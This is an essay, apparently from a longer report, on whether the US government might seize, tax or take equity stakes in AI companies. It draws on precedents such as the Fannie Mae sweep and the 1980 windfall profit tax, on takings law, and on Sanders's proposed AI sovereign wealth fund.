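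| Intel, 2025 | Turned promised grants into a stake of about 10% | Industrial policy | Paper gain of about $7 billion by the end of 2025 |
| Oil companies, 1980 | Taxed the gains from higher oil prices | Revenue | $80 billion, or about $38 billion after deductions |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2012 | Rewrote the terms of a rescue to take nearly all their profits | Revenue | $301 billion in dividends since 2008, for $191 billion put in |
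| Nvidia, 2025 | Demanded a share of its chip sales to China | Revenue | Little, if anything, by early 2026 |

The wartime takeovers show no sign of a revenue motive. When President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, loaded freight cars were jammed around the Atlantic ports. Congress guaranteed the owners their average income from the three years to June 1917, a period that included record profits. Taxpayers covered the losses when costs rose faster than freight rates. A government that wanted the railroads' profits would have offered the owners much less.

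AIG and General Motors were earning no rents that the government could take when it rescued them. The treasury's gain or loss depended mostly on how well each company recovered before the government sold its shares. The treasury recovered only about $39 billion of the $50 billion it put into General Motors, although the tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, mentions the company as a stake that the government sold at a gain.

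Intel is harder to classify. Under a 2022 law, the Commerce Department had promised the chip maker grants for building American factories. In August 2025, two weeks after President Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, the government exchanged $8.9 billion of unpaid grants for 433 million new shares. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $24.80, so it immediately gained nearly $2 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. By the end of the year, the stake was worth about $16 billion.

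A stake that a state receives in return for a subsidy is not a seizure. But Intel already had a claim to these grants if it built the factories, so the government expropriated something, in the economists' broad sense, when it asked for shares as well. In return, the government dropped most of the conditions on the grants, including a clause that would have given the government a share of unexpectedly high profits. The government took a passive stake with no seat on the board.

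The reactions Avi-Yonah collects were mostly hostile. Steven Rattner, who ran the General Motors rescue, said that such deals could "reasonably be called extortion". Two former officials who had managed the grants asked whether policymakers would set chip strategy as stewards of the nation or as shareholders. Avi-Yonah considers some of the criticism exaggerated, since Taiwan's government also helped build the company that dominates chip manufacturing. Reviving American chip making seems to have mattered more than the money. Intel had stopped paying dividends, so the government would get no cash until it sold shares.

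### The windfall profit tax of 1980

The United States had its best opportunity to seize companies for their rents during the oil boom of the 1970s, but it capped their prices and then taxed them instead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* traces the tax to the price controls that President Richard Nixon introduced in 1971. By 1979 companies had to sell oil from older fields for about $5.86 a barrel, while uncontrolled oil sold for $18.50. The controls gave much of the rent to customers. When President Jimmy Carter decided to remove the controls, he proposed a tax so that the oil companies would not keep the whole gain.

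Congress passed the tax in 1980. Despite its name, it was an excise, a tax on an activity or product. It applied to the difference between the market price of a barrel and a base price that rose with inflation. For oil from older fields, the base price was $12.81 in 1980, and large companies paid 70% of the difference. At that year's average world price of $32.37, they would have owed 70% of $19.56, or $13.69 a barrel. Rates were lower for newly discovered oil and for small producers.

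The government had projected gross receipts of $393 billion but collected only $80 billion between 1980 and 1988. Companies could deduct the windfall tax from their taxable income, so at the 46% corporate rate, each dollar of it reduced income tax receipts by up to 46 cents. After such deductions, the tax raised about $38 billion, compared with a projected $175 billion. Receipts also fell far short of the lower projection reported in Tax Notes (2005), roughly $225 billion for 1980 to 1991.

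The main reason was that oil became cheaper. The average world price was $13.25 in 1988, while the base price for older oil had risen to $19.54, so there was no windfall left to tax. Congress repealed the tax that August. It had been difficult to administer, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that it reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2% and 8%. Like a royalty, the tax was calculated without deducting production costs, although the law limited it to 90% of the profit on each barrel.

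These receipts don't show that a seizure would have raised more. A government that took over the oil companies in 1980 would have suffered the same fall in prices, and would have lost a lot of money if it had paid the 1980 price for them. In the 1970s Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed a federal oil and gas company, but it would have explored public land rather than taken over private companies, and Congress never created it. The main lesson for AI is that if competition lowers the price of using the models, a government that planned its budget around AI rents could be as disappointed as Congress was in the 1980s.

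### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The closest American case to a seizure for revenue began as a rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shareholder-owned companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from banks and guarantee them for investors. In September 2008, when mortgage losses threatened to bankrupt them, a federal agency placed them under conservatorship, a form of government control meant to be temporary. The Treasury promised to cover their losses. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026), it received preferred shares that paid 10% a year and the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock for almost nothing.

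By 2012 the companies owed the Treasury about $19 billion a year in dividends, and they had sometimes borrowed from the Treasury to pay them. That August, just as they were returning to profit, the Treasury and the agency changed the terms. From 2013 each company had to pay the Treasury its entire net worth above a small reserve every quarter. The payment therefore roughly equalled the company's profit, whether that was nothing or $50 billion. Shareholders called this the net worth sweep.

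In the first year the companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion. This sum was unusually large because the companies were profitable again, so accounting rules let them count tax savings they had previously written off. Over the first four years they paid roughly $200 billion, at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old 10% dividend.

By the end of 2025, Fannie Mae had received $119.8 billion from the Treasury and paid it $181.4 billion, according to the White House budget (2026). Freddie Mac had received $71.6 billion and paid $119.7 billion, according to the previous year's budget (govinfo). Together they had paid about $110 billion more than they received, but the payments had not reduced what they owed on the preferred shares.

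The Treasury said the new terms would stop the companies from borrowing to pay dividends and would speed up the closure that officials then planned, and neither reason required it to expect a windfall. But it also said that every dollar the companies earned should benefit taxpayers, and the dividends went into the government's general fund. The change also came just as profits were returning, so revenue was very probably a major motive. Part of the money was fair payment for risk, because in 2008 the Treasury had promised to cover the companies' losses when private investors would not.

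The Treasury began letting the companies keep more of their profits in 2019 and suspended their cash payments in 2021. Its claim on them has kept growing by roughly the amount they retain, and it grew by $26.8 billion in the year to September 2025. At the end of that period, the Treasury valued its stakes at $374.5 billion, and the companies were still under conservatorship after seventeen years.

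The shareholders sued and mostly lost. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted within its powers, because the 2008 rescue law let it consider the public's interests as well as the companies'. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claim that the government had taken property without compensation. It reasoned that the companies had lost the right to keep the government away from their money once the agency lawfully controlled them.

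The shareholders did win one case. In 2023 a jury found that the change had broken an implied promise of fair dealing in the shareholders' contracts, and awarded them $612 million. That is about 0.5% of the extra $124 billion, and the companies, not the Treasury, recorded the cost.

The sweep was an unusually clear case of the commitment problem, because one part of the government controlled the companies and agreed to new terms with another, with no private owner negotiating for the shareholders. A government that takes control of a company to rescue it may therefore find it legally easy to take the profits years later. A government that nationalized OpenAI and Anthropic after investors had abandoned them, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose, would be well placed to collect rents once the companies recovered.

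### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

In 2025 the Trump administration asked for part of the revenue of Nvidia, the company that earns the largest rents from AI. In April the administration had blocked sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for that market to comply with earlier export rules. In August it agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia paid the government 15% of the revenue from them, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

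The deal put revenue ahead of security. Officials had restricted the chips because they feared that China's military would benefit from them, and Nvidia's payment of 15% of the price didn't change how China could use them.

The arrangement had two legal problems. The Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export license applications. Nvidia told investors later in August that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment. China also discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

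In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received a 25% share. In January 2026 the government changed the payment's legal form. New license rules required the chips, which come from Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing before going to China, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on them when they arrived. The charge was therefore formally on imports rather than exports. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from these licenses and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

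Companies have good reason not to challenge such deals in court. Nvidia would have earned nothing in China without a license, so it was better off keeping 75% of the revenue from a profitable chip. At its average margin of 67 cents per dollar of revenue, a 25% charge takes about 37% of the profit before ordinary tax. Others who object, such as taxpayers, usually have no right to sue.

### What the Constitution requires for a seizure

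The Fifth Amendment says that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". The public-use condition would do little to stop a seizure for revenue or distribution. In Hawaii in the 1960s, 72 private landowners held 47% of all the land, so the state used its power of compulsory purchase to transfer plots to the tenants who lived on them. The Supreme Court unanimously approved this in 1984. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it also accepted economic development, including higher tax revenue, as a public use.

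Compensation is a much stronger protection. Courts normally award the market value of what the owner has lost, so a government taking an AI company would have to pay for the future rents investors expect. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, half the company would have cost at least $850 billion. As in the earlier oil company example, a government that has to pay full value gains only if it can earn more from the company than its owners could.

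A government could try to lower the price by threatening a seizure first, but American courts generally ignore changes in value that the government's own plan has caused. A court would still have trouble estimating what an AI company's shares would have been worth without years of political threats. The government also could not avoid paying by copying a model instead of taking shares. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and the weights of an unreleased model are probably a trade secret.

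The government does not have to compensate owners before seizing their property. When Congress has authorized a taking, owners usually cannot stop it and have to sue for payment afterwards, which can take years. Owners can get a court to block a takeover if the government had no authority for it, as the steel companies did in 1952.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike was due to begin. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to do so without Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

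A president who ordered the seizure of an AI company for its profits would have a weaker case than Truman, who could cite a war. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use to direct military supplies, once allowed them to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Raising revenue is also Congress's job, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not allow Trump to impose tariffs.

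Congress may also need to approve stakes that companies agree to give the government. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration would probably need congressional authorization to hold shares in private companies, or would have to use a government-affiliated body. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says that an executive order cannot create the sovereign wealth fund Trump called for in 2025. Presidents have more freedom in practice, because they can use existing subsidy programs and companies that agree to a deal rarely sue. Avi-Yonah notes that in May 2026 the government announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing companies.

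In *Starr International v. United States*, Starr, a large AIG shareholder, argued that the Federal Reserve had acted illegally in 2008 by taking almost 80% of the company in return for a rescue loan. In 2015 a judge agreed, ruling that the law let the Federal Reserve charge interest on the loan but not demand ownership. He still awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless.

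An appeals court threw out the first part of that ruling in 2017. The government's new shares had reduced the value of everyone else's, and the court decided that only AIG could sue over that kind of harm. AIG's board had already chosen not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the legality of the stake remains unsettled.

### Is a levy paid in stock a tax or a taking?

The government does not owe compensation for a tax, so the legality of Bernie Sanders's plan depends heavily on whether courts would consider it a tax. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls the levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Large AI companies would have to pay it by issuing new shares to the government until it held half of each class.

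Suppose a company worth $100 billion has 100 shares, and it gives the government 100 new ones. The old owners keep all their shares, but these are now only half the company, worth $50 billion. If the government had instead taken 50 of the original 100 shares, the owners would have lost the same amount.

The law professor Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this is confiscation whatever the bill calls it. Otherwise, he says, the government could take a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in rights to the land. He also points out that Sanders wants control over how the companies use AI, and control is a central part of ownership. He thinks taking only half makes no difference. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court required compensation even for a small piece of a building's roof that a cable company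 occupied under a New York law.

The law professors who designed the levy, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, give its main defense in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They argue that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them, and that governments have often accepted taxes in forms other than money. Courts have also given legislatures great freedom over taxes. The paper quotes a standard from a 1915 case about special assessments, which are charges on landowners for public works. Under that standard, a charge fails only if it is so arbitrary that it amounts to "mere confiscation of particular property".

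Bearer-Friend and Polcz's best precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law requiring oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells or the equivalent in money. Maryland used the shells to restore its oyster beds. In a later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they note that the Court treated the shells as "ordinary articles of commerce" and argue that corporate shares fit the same description.

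The hardest precedent for the levy's defenders is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the oyster case, *Leonard v. Earle*. To keep raisin prices up, a federal program made growers give the government part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year. The Court held that this was a taking. It distinguished *Leonard* because wild oysters in Maryland belonged to the state, so the packers were paying for a public resource, while the raisins were the growers' own property.

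Sanders's bill declares that AI is "a public resource" whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. If courts accepted that, AI companies would look more like oyster packers than raisin growers. But authors and publishers, not the public, own most of those books and songs, and a payment to the treasury would not compensate them individually. Somin adds that almost every product relies on earlier knowledge, so the same argument would justify taking almost anything. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly objects to Sanders's comparison with Norway and Alaska, because their wealth funds came from oil and minerals that the government already owned or controlled.

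Defenders of the levy can reply that the raisin program was not a tax. The Supreme Court has said clearly that taxes are not takings, and in 2012 it upheld a payment required by President Barack Obama's health law as a tax even though the law called it a penalty. But a court that disregards the name of a charge could also decide that something called a tax is really a taking.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the biggest obstacle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable, as money is. Some judges have used fungibility to distinguish a tax from a taking, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that no court has tested whether publicly traded shares qualify. Anthropic's A shares might, since holders can sell them for cash on the stock exchange. The single shares held by its founders' company and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be much harder to treat as money, because they have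 no market price and exist only to give their holders control. The bill would apply to these shares too, because it requires half of every class.

According to Glogower (2024), whom Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite, a charge looks more like a taking if it targets a particular person, applies to a particular piece of property, or funds a particular purpose. The bill covers every company above a threshold of AI sales, which makes it look less like a taking, although only a limited number would qualify. Its purpose, supporting living standards in general, is also broad. But it requires a specific kind of property, newly issued stock, and unlike Maryland's oyster law, it does not let a company pay in money instead.

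No court has ruled on a federal levy that a company can pay only in its own shares, and none can rule on Sanders's bill unless it becomes law. The challengers seem to have the stronger case as long as companies must pay the levy in voting shares. A smaller levy payable in cash or nonvoting shares would be easier to defend as a tax, but it would do less to give the public a say over AI, which is one of the bill's aims.

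The *Starr* case could also affect who can sue. If issuing new shares harms only the company, its shareholders may have to rely on the board to go to court. After the levy, the government would hold half the votes that elect the board, so the company would have to sue early.

### Would the levy have to be divided among the states?

Even if the levy is a tax, it could still fail if courts called it a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion direct taxes, so each state's share of the revenue must equal its share of the population. Suppose two states have the same number of people, but one has AI companies worth $900 billion and the other has AI companies worth $100 billion. To collect $500 billion, Congress would have to raise $250 billion in each state, at a rate of 28% in the first and 250% in the second. A state without any AI companies would have nothing to tax, so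 Congress could not legally collect an apportioned levy.

The Constitution does not define a direct tax and gives only one example, a tax on each person. In 1796 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an unapportioned tax on carriages, and some justices suggested that only taxes on people and land were direct. In 1895 the Court took a much wider view and struck down an income tax because it reached income from property. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed that result in 1913, but only for taxes on income.

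Schizer and Calabresi (2025) argue in *Wealth Taxes Under the Constitution* that a wealth tax is a direct tax under the text's original meaning. A one-time charge of half a company's stock looks a lot like a wealth tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say their proposal could count as an excise but concede that people would probably see it as a property tax in its economic effect.

The argument for an excise has some precedent. In 1911, before the Sixteenth Amendment, the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporate income as an excise on the privilege of doing business as a corporation. From 1916 to 1926 Congress also charged companies an annual excise based on the value of their stock. An excise has to follow the same rules throughout the country, but the Court interprets this requirement loosely. In 1983 it unanimously upheld the windfall profit tax even though the law exempted some Alaskan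 oil.

The old stock tax, however, was at most $1 a year for every $1,000 of value, while Sanders's levy would take $500. The levy would also depend very little on how much AI business a company does. Under the bill, a company with $201 million of AI sales would owe half its stock, and one with $199 million would owe nothing. A charge on an activity usually rises with the activity, so the levy is harder to describe as an excise.

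The Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether a federal wealth tax is constitutional. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), it upheld a one-time tax that American shareholders had to pay on foreign companies' undistributed profits, but said its decision did not cover taxes on wealth. In *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, Brooks and Gamage consider the outcome of a court challenge uncertain enough that Congress should draft any wealth tax to allow for losing.

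Congress can avoid nearly all of these problems by taxing profits. The Sixteenth Amendment lets it tax income without apportioning the tax among the states by population, and the Constitution sets no maximum rate. During the Second World War, Congress taxed profits above a normal level at up to 95%. It could probably apply Norway's 78% rate to future AI profits above a normal return without compensating the owners.

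American law also permits the government to remove rents by controlling prices. Avi-Yonah writes that, from the late nineteenth century, legislatures treated railroads, power companies and many other businesses as public utilities and regulated what they charged. Since 1944 the Supreme Court has generally accepted such price limits if they let a company cover its costs and earn enough to attract investors. That is close to the definition of a normal return, so a regulator could in principle remove all of an AI company's rent without taking any shares. But the rent would go to the company's customers, including foreign customers unless the rules applied only to domestic sales, and the treasury would collect less corporate tax.

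## Would public stakes and taxes on AI prevent a seizure or lead to one?

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies proposed giving the public stakes in AI companies, ranging from 5% of a single company to half of every large one. Some supporters hope a share of the profits will satisfy voters who might otherwise demand a takeover, while some opponents expect any public share to grow until the state controls the companies.

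### Half the stock of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders introduced the largest proposal, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on June 18. According to the U.S. Senate summary, the bill covers companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would have 90 days to give half its equity to a new public fund, as would any company that crossed the threshold later. Moving the head office abroad would not exempt a company that kept its American managers or most of its shareholders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds that a company issuing more shares, even to pay its staff, would owe the fund half of them.

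Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, with no more than four from one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, as well as financial solvency. In his New York Times essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised the government as many seats on each company's board as the other owners have.

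*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year. That comes to $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans, which matches the promised payment of "more than $1,000". But payments of that size would use the whole $350 billion and leave nothing for health care, education and housing, which the fund is also meant to support.

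The source of the $350 billion is less clear. Axios reports that the bill bars the fund from selling its shares, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who designed the levy, expected regular sales. Without sales, the fund would have to borrow or rely on dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is more than twice Nvidia's latest annualized operating profit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits to distribute. The payments would therefore require much larger AI profits or a change to the bill.

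Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would lose no money it had spent, but if the shares lost half their value, a household's yearly payment would also fall by half.

Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth from AI companies and to have a say in what those companies do. A tax that raised the same $350 billion would achieve only the first aim. He told the Associated Press that people like Altman and Trump might think they could "buy off the public" with 5% of profits, and that he was proposing something very different.

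Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders can introduce it again. But in a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund (cited in Schena, 2026). Most people had probably only just heard of the plan, and support may fall if opponents campaign on its effect on retirement savings.

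### What Trump and the AI companies have offered

Trump has given no figure for the public's share. On June 5 he said making Americans partners in the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and "would make 'em rich". According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, and Trump and some executives thought sharing the wealth would improve AI's poor public image. A politician with that motive needs payments large enough for voters to notice, but these may be far smaller than the budget would need. Lichtenberg reports that Republican strategists were watching unease about AI grow among Trump's voters.

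OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas in the company's April policy paper, including the public wealth fund, as "intentionally early and exploratory". In July the Financial Times reported that the company had offered the government a 5% stake. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund modelled loosely on Alaska's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, and they were worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The plan envisaged similar gifts from Google, Meta and Anthropic, but Tom's Hardware noted that none had agreed to take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

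The table shows what stakes of different sizes would pay each American if the fund distributed 5% of its value a year.

| Public stake | Value | Paid out each year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

A gift worth $6 a year to each citizen is fiscally unimportant, so OpenAI is probably offering it for political reasons. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to gain favor with the administration. The Next Web sees it as a hedge against something much larger, such as Sanders's 50% levy. Both readings could be right, since the administration could help stop that levy.

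Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests public ownership only as a response to extreme unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, the government would expand the investment accounts it already offers and let them hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At 10%, the priority would be more generous unemployment insurance. At unprecedented levels, Anthropic suggests a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or sharing equity, but says it is less certain of the right answers there.

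Sanders says Anthropic proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. But that phrase comes from an earlier list of ideas that Anthropic published with a warning that they were not necessarily its own positions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more definite about taxes. In June he suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Reuters, citing the news site NOTUS, reported that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the government.

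None of these proposals had produced a public stake by the end of October. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected some of the largest public pension plans to profit from AI shares long before any of the proposals took effect.

In March 2025 Lee Jae-myung, then South Korea's opposition leader, raised a similar idea. He imagined a Korean company as successful as Nvidia in which the public owned 30%, so that the country would depend less on taxes. Opponents called this socialism. Lee became president that June, and his government set up a fund of 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, to finance AI, chips and other advanced industries over five years. Such a fund invests in companies that want its money, so any stake it acquires is not a seizure.

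### Is AI a public resource like oil?

Sanders justifies his levy by comparing AI with oil. AI companies trained their models on what the public wrote, mostly without permission or payment, and he argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth". His examples are the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska.

As the Cato Institute objects, Alaska and Norway already had a claim to their oil. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay and leased it to oil companies, and since 1976 its constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into its Permanent Fund. Neither government filled its fund by taking shares from oil companies. Sanders would have the government claim a stake in AI companies after they had spent the money and built the models.

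Alaska's and Norway's funds also hold much more per person than Sanders's would. Alaska paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 from a fund that holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident. Zuckerman estimates in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Norway's fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,000 per American but is meant to pay the same $1,000 as Alaska's.

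Selling oil also leaves less of it for later generations, which is a strong reason to save the proceeds. But training a model on a book does not use up the book.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the public deserves a share because the models would be worthless without its data. The models would also be worthless without chips or engineers, so this argument does not settle how large the share should be. It also does not show that the data is the source of the rent. If ten companies can train on the same public text, competition should pass most of its value to customers through lower prices. A company that still earns a rent probably has something its rivals lack, such as better research or a scarce chip.

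The bill would also cover Nvidia, which currently earns the largest rents in the industry and whose chip designs owe little to the songs and other public work used to train AI models. Sanders could reply that people buy the chips to run models trained on public text, but the same reasoning would give the public a share of the power stations that supply those models with electricity.

The payments would go only to Americans, although people all over the world wrote the training text. If writing the text creates a claim to the profits, French and Korean writers have one too, and their governments could use Sanders's argument to tax American AI companies or seize their local property.

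The argument that AI was built from the public's work matters for political reasons. A government can justify taxing rents without it, since economists recommend taxing them whoever supplied the raw material. But Sanders says that AI companies have stolen the public's work and that "it's time for us to reclaim it". Voters who agree may see a tax as only partial repayment, which would make it harder for any tax to end the demand for public ownership.

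Zuckerman reports another objection to the comparison, that countries usually create wealth funds to invest a surplus, while the United States runs a deficit. Economists on the left and right have warned that an American fund would mean more debt. Sanders's fund would receive its shares for free, but the government could sell them to repay debt. If it kept them instead, it would in effect be borrowing to own AI stocks.

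### Would a state that owns shares regulate more leniently?

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Bernie Sanders's aims but think public shareholding would defeat those aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, they argue that if a public fund owned part of Nvidia, its managers would want the company to grow from $5 trillion to $10 trillion as much as any private investor would, and would therefore support more chip sales and fewer rules. The two writers also think AI billionaires are open to giving up stock because they expect to get more back through favorable policies.

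OpenAI's offer shows how such a conflict could arise. When the Financial Times reported it, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If the government had owned 5% of the company, a delay that cut OpenAI's value of $852 billion by a tenth would have cost the public $4.3 billion. With Sanders's 50%, the loss would have been about $43 billion.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the companies, but taxes create a similar conflict. A government that taxes profits at 21% has the same financial interest in them as the owner of a 21% nonvoting share. At Norway's rate of 78%, that interest would be far larger than the stake Bernie Sanders proposes. A tax on AI use would give the government a reason to encourage it.

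One advantage of taxes is that they normally apply to every company in an industry, so the government gains little if one AI company takes business from another. A government that owned part of OpenAI alone would want OpenAI to beat its competitors. A public fund would also give voters a financial reason to oppose new safety rules, which could reduce the payment each household receives.

The critics' evidence from Norway is mixed. Schneier and Nathan Sanders say that the wealth fund's stakes in oil companies have not led those companies to protect the environment, and that dependence on the companies has held the government back. But the fund invests only abroad, and the government's financial interest in Norway's oil industry comes instead from taxes, direct stakes in the fields and its two-thirds share of Equinor. Despite that interest, Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore production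 since 1991, and it has kept licensing new exploration.

Free-market critics mostly worry that a shareholding government would interfere too much. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's plan and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The R Street Institute, a think tank, expects companies to compete for officials' favor instead of customers, and fears that officials would pressure companies over their models' outputs. It points out that the Trump administration has used a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

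The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* goes further and argues that sharing in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction". The U.S. Steel case does not support this, because the government's stake there is a single share with veto rights and no claim on profits. Its Intel stake carries a claim on profits but no board seat. A government needs votes or vetoes to direct a company, and it can hold those without sharing in the profits.

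Supporters of public ownership dispute that it always corrupts governments or companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that public shareholders in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault have limited the movement of jobs abroad. Bearer-Friend and Polcz agree that a private deal between Trump and Altman would be corrupt, since the companies could offer shares in return for weaker regulation. They think that a tax passed by Congress, with a commission modeled on the Federal Reserve and strict conflict-of-interest rules, would avoid this. Even a commission that resisted bribes could favor the companies, however, because its payments to households would depend on the companies' share prices.

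Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that governments build their own AI models to compete with private ones, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. This would avoid state ownership of the companies and might also reduce their rents. Schneier and Sanders admit, however, that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models.

Two months later, Schneier and Sanders argued for nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, which would rescue the companies rather than capture their rents. Under their proposal, the government would pay researchers on civil-service scales, offer executives and investors no generous settlement, and run the computing side like a public utility. This is compatible with their earlier objection, because a government that runs a failed company as a public service has no share price to protect.

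### Would a tax on AI profits remove the motive?

A tax does most to prevent a seizure if it takes a larger share when profits are high. Most of the AI taxes American politicians and commentators have discussed do not work this way. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centers' energy use. Others favor a tax on tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Both would work like a royalty on oil, which is charged on production rather than profit.

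A fixed token tax could also become heavier as profits fell. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens takes 5% of a company's revenue if it charges $10 per million, but 50% if competition lowers the price to $1. The company could pay less by changing how it divides text into tokens, and people who ran an open-weight model on their own computers might pay nothing. A tax like this might raise useful revenue, but it would barely affect a company with high prices and large rents.

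AI companies could also promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed such a promise, called the Windfall Clause, in 2020. In their illustrative version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

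With world output at about $125 trillion, a company that made this promise and earned $310 billion, Nvidia's latest annual rate, would give away about $1.9 billion. One that earned $2.5 trillion would give away about $261 billion, a tenth of its profit. The promise costs a company little when it is made, which is a reason to ask for it early. But it would give away little of the rents earned in 2026, and the money would benefit people around the world, so a government that wanted revenue for its own budget would still have most of its motive to seize the company.

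In the earlier example of a boom, the company's rent rises from 100 to 400 for one year, and the state can gain 760 by seizing the company without compensation. The state would need to receive that much to do as well by leaving the company alone. The table shows what it would gain by doing so under different arrangements. It assumes that a public stake receives its full share of after-tax profit each year.

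| What the state receives | Share of the rent | Value to the state of leaving the company private |
|---|---|---|
| 21% tax | 21% | 273 |
| 21% tax and a 5% stake | 25% | 324 |
| 21% tax and a 50% stake | 60.5% | 787 |
| 78% tax | 78% | 1,014 |

A 5% stake closes about a tenth of the gap between 273 and 760. At the American tax rate, the government would need a stake of at least 47% to make seizure unprofitable, which is close to the stake Sanders wants. Taking a stake that large against the owners' wishes would itself be a seizure. Norway's tax rate would remove the gain from seizure and leave all the shares in private hands.

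These numbers apply only if the state pays the owners nothing. If the state expected a court to award the owners 47% of what they lost, seizing the company would be no more profitable than taxing it at 21%. The Fifth Amendment requires full compensation, so it protects AI companies much better than a 5% gift would, as long as the courts enforce it.

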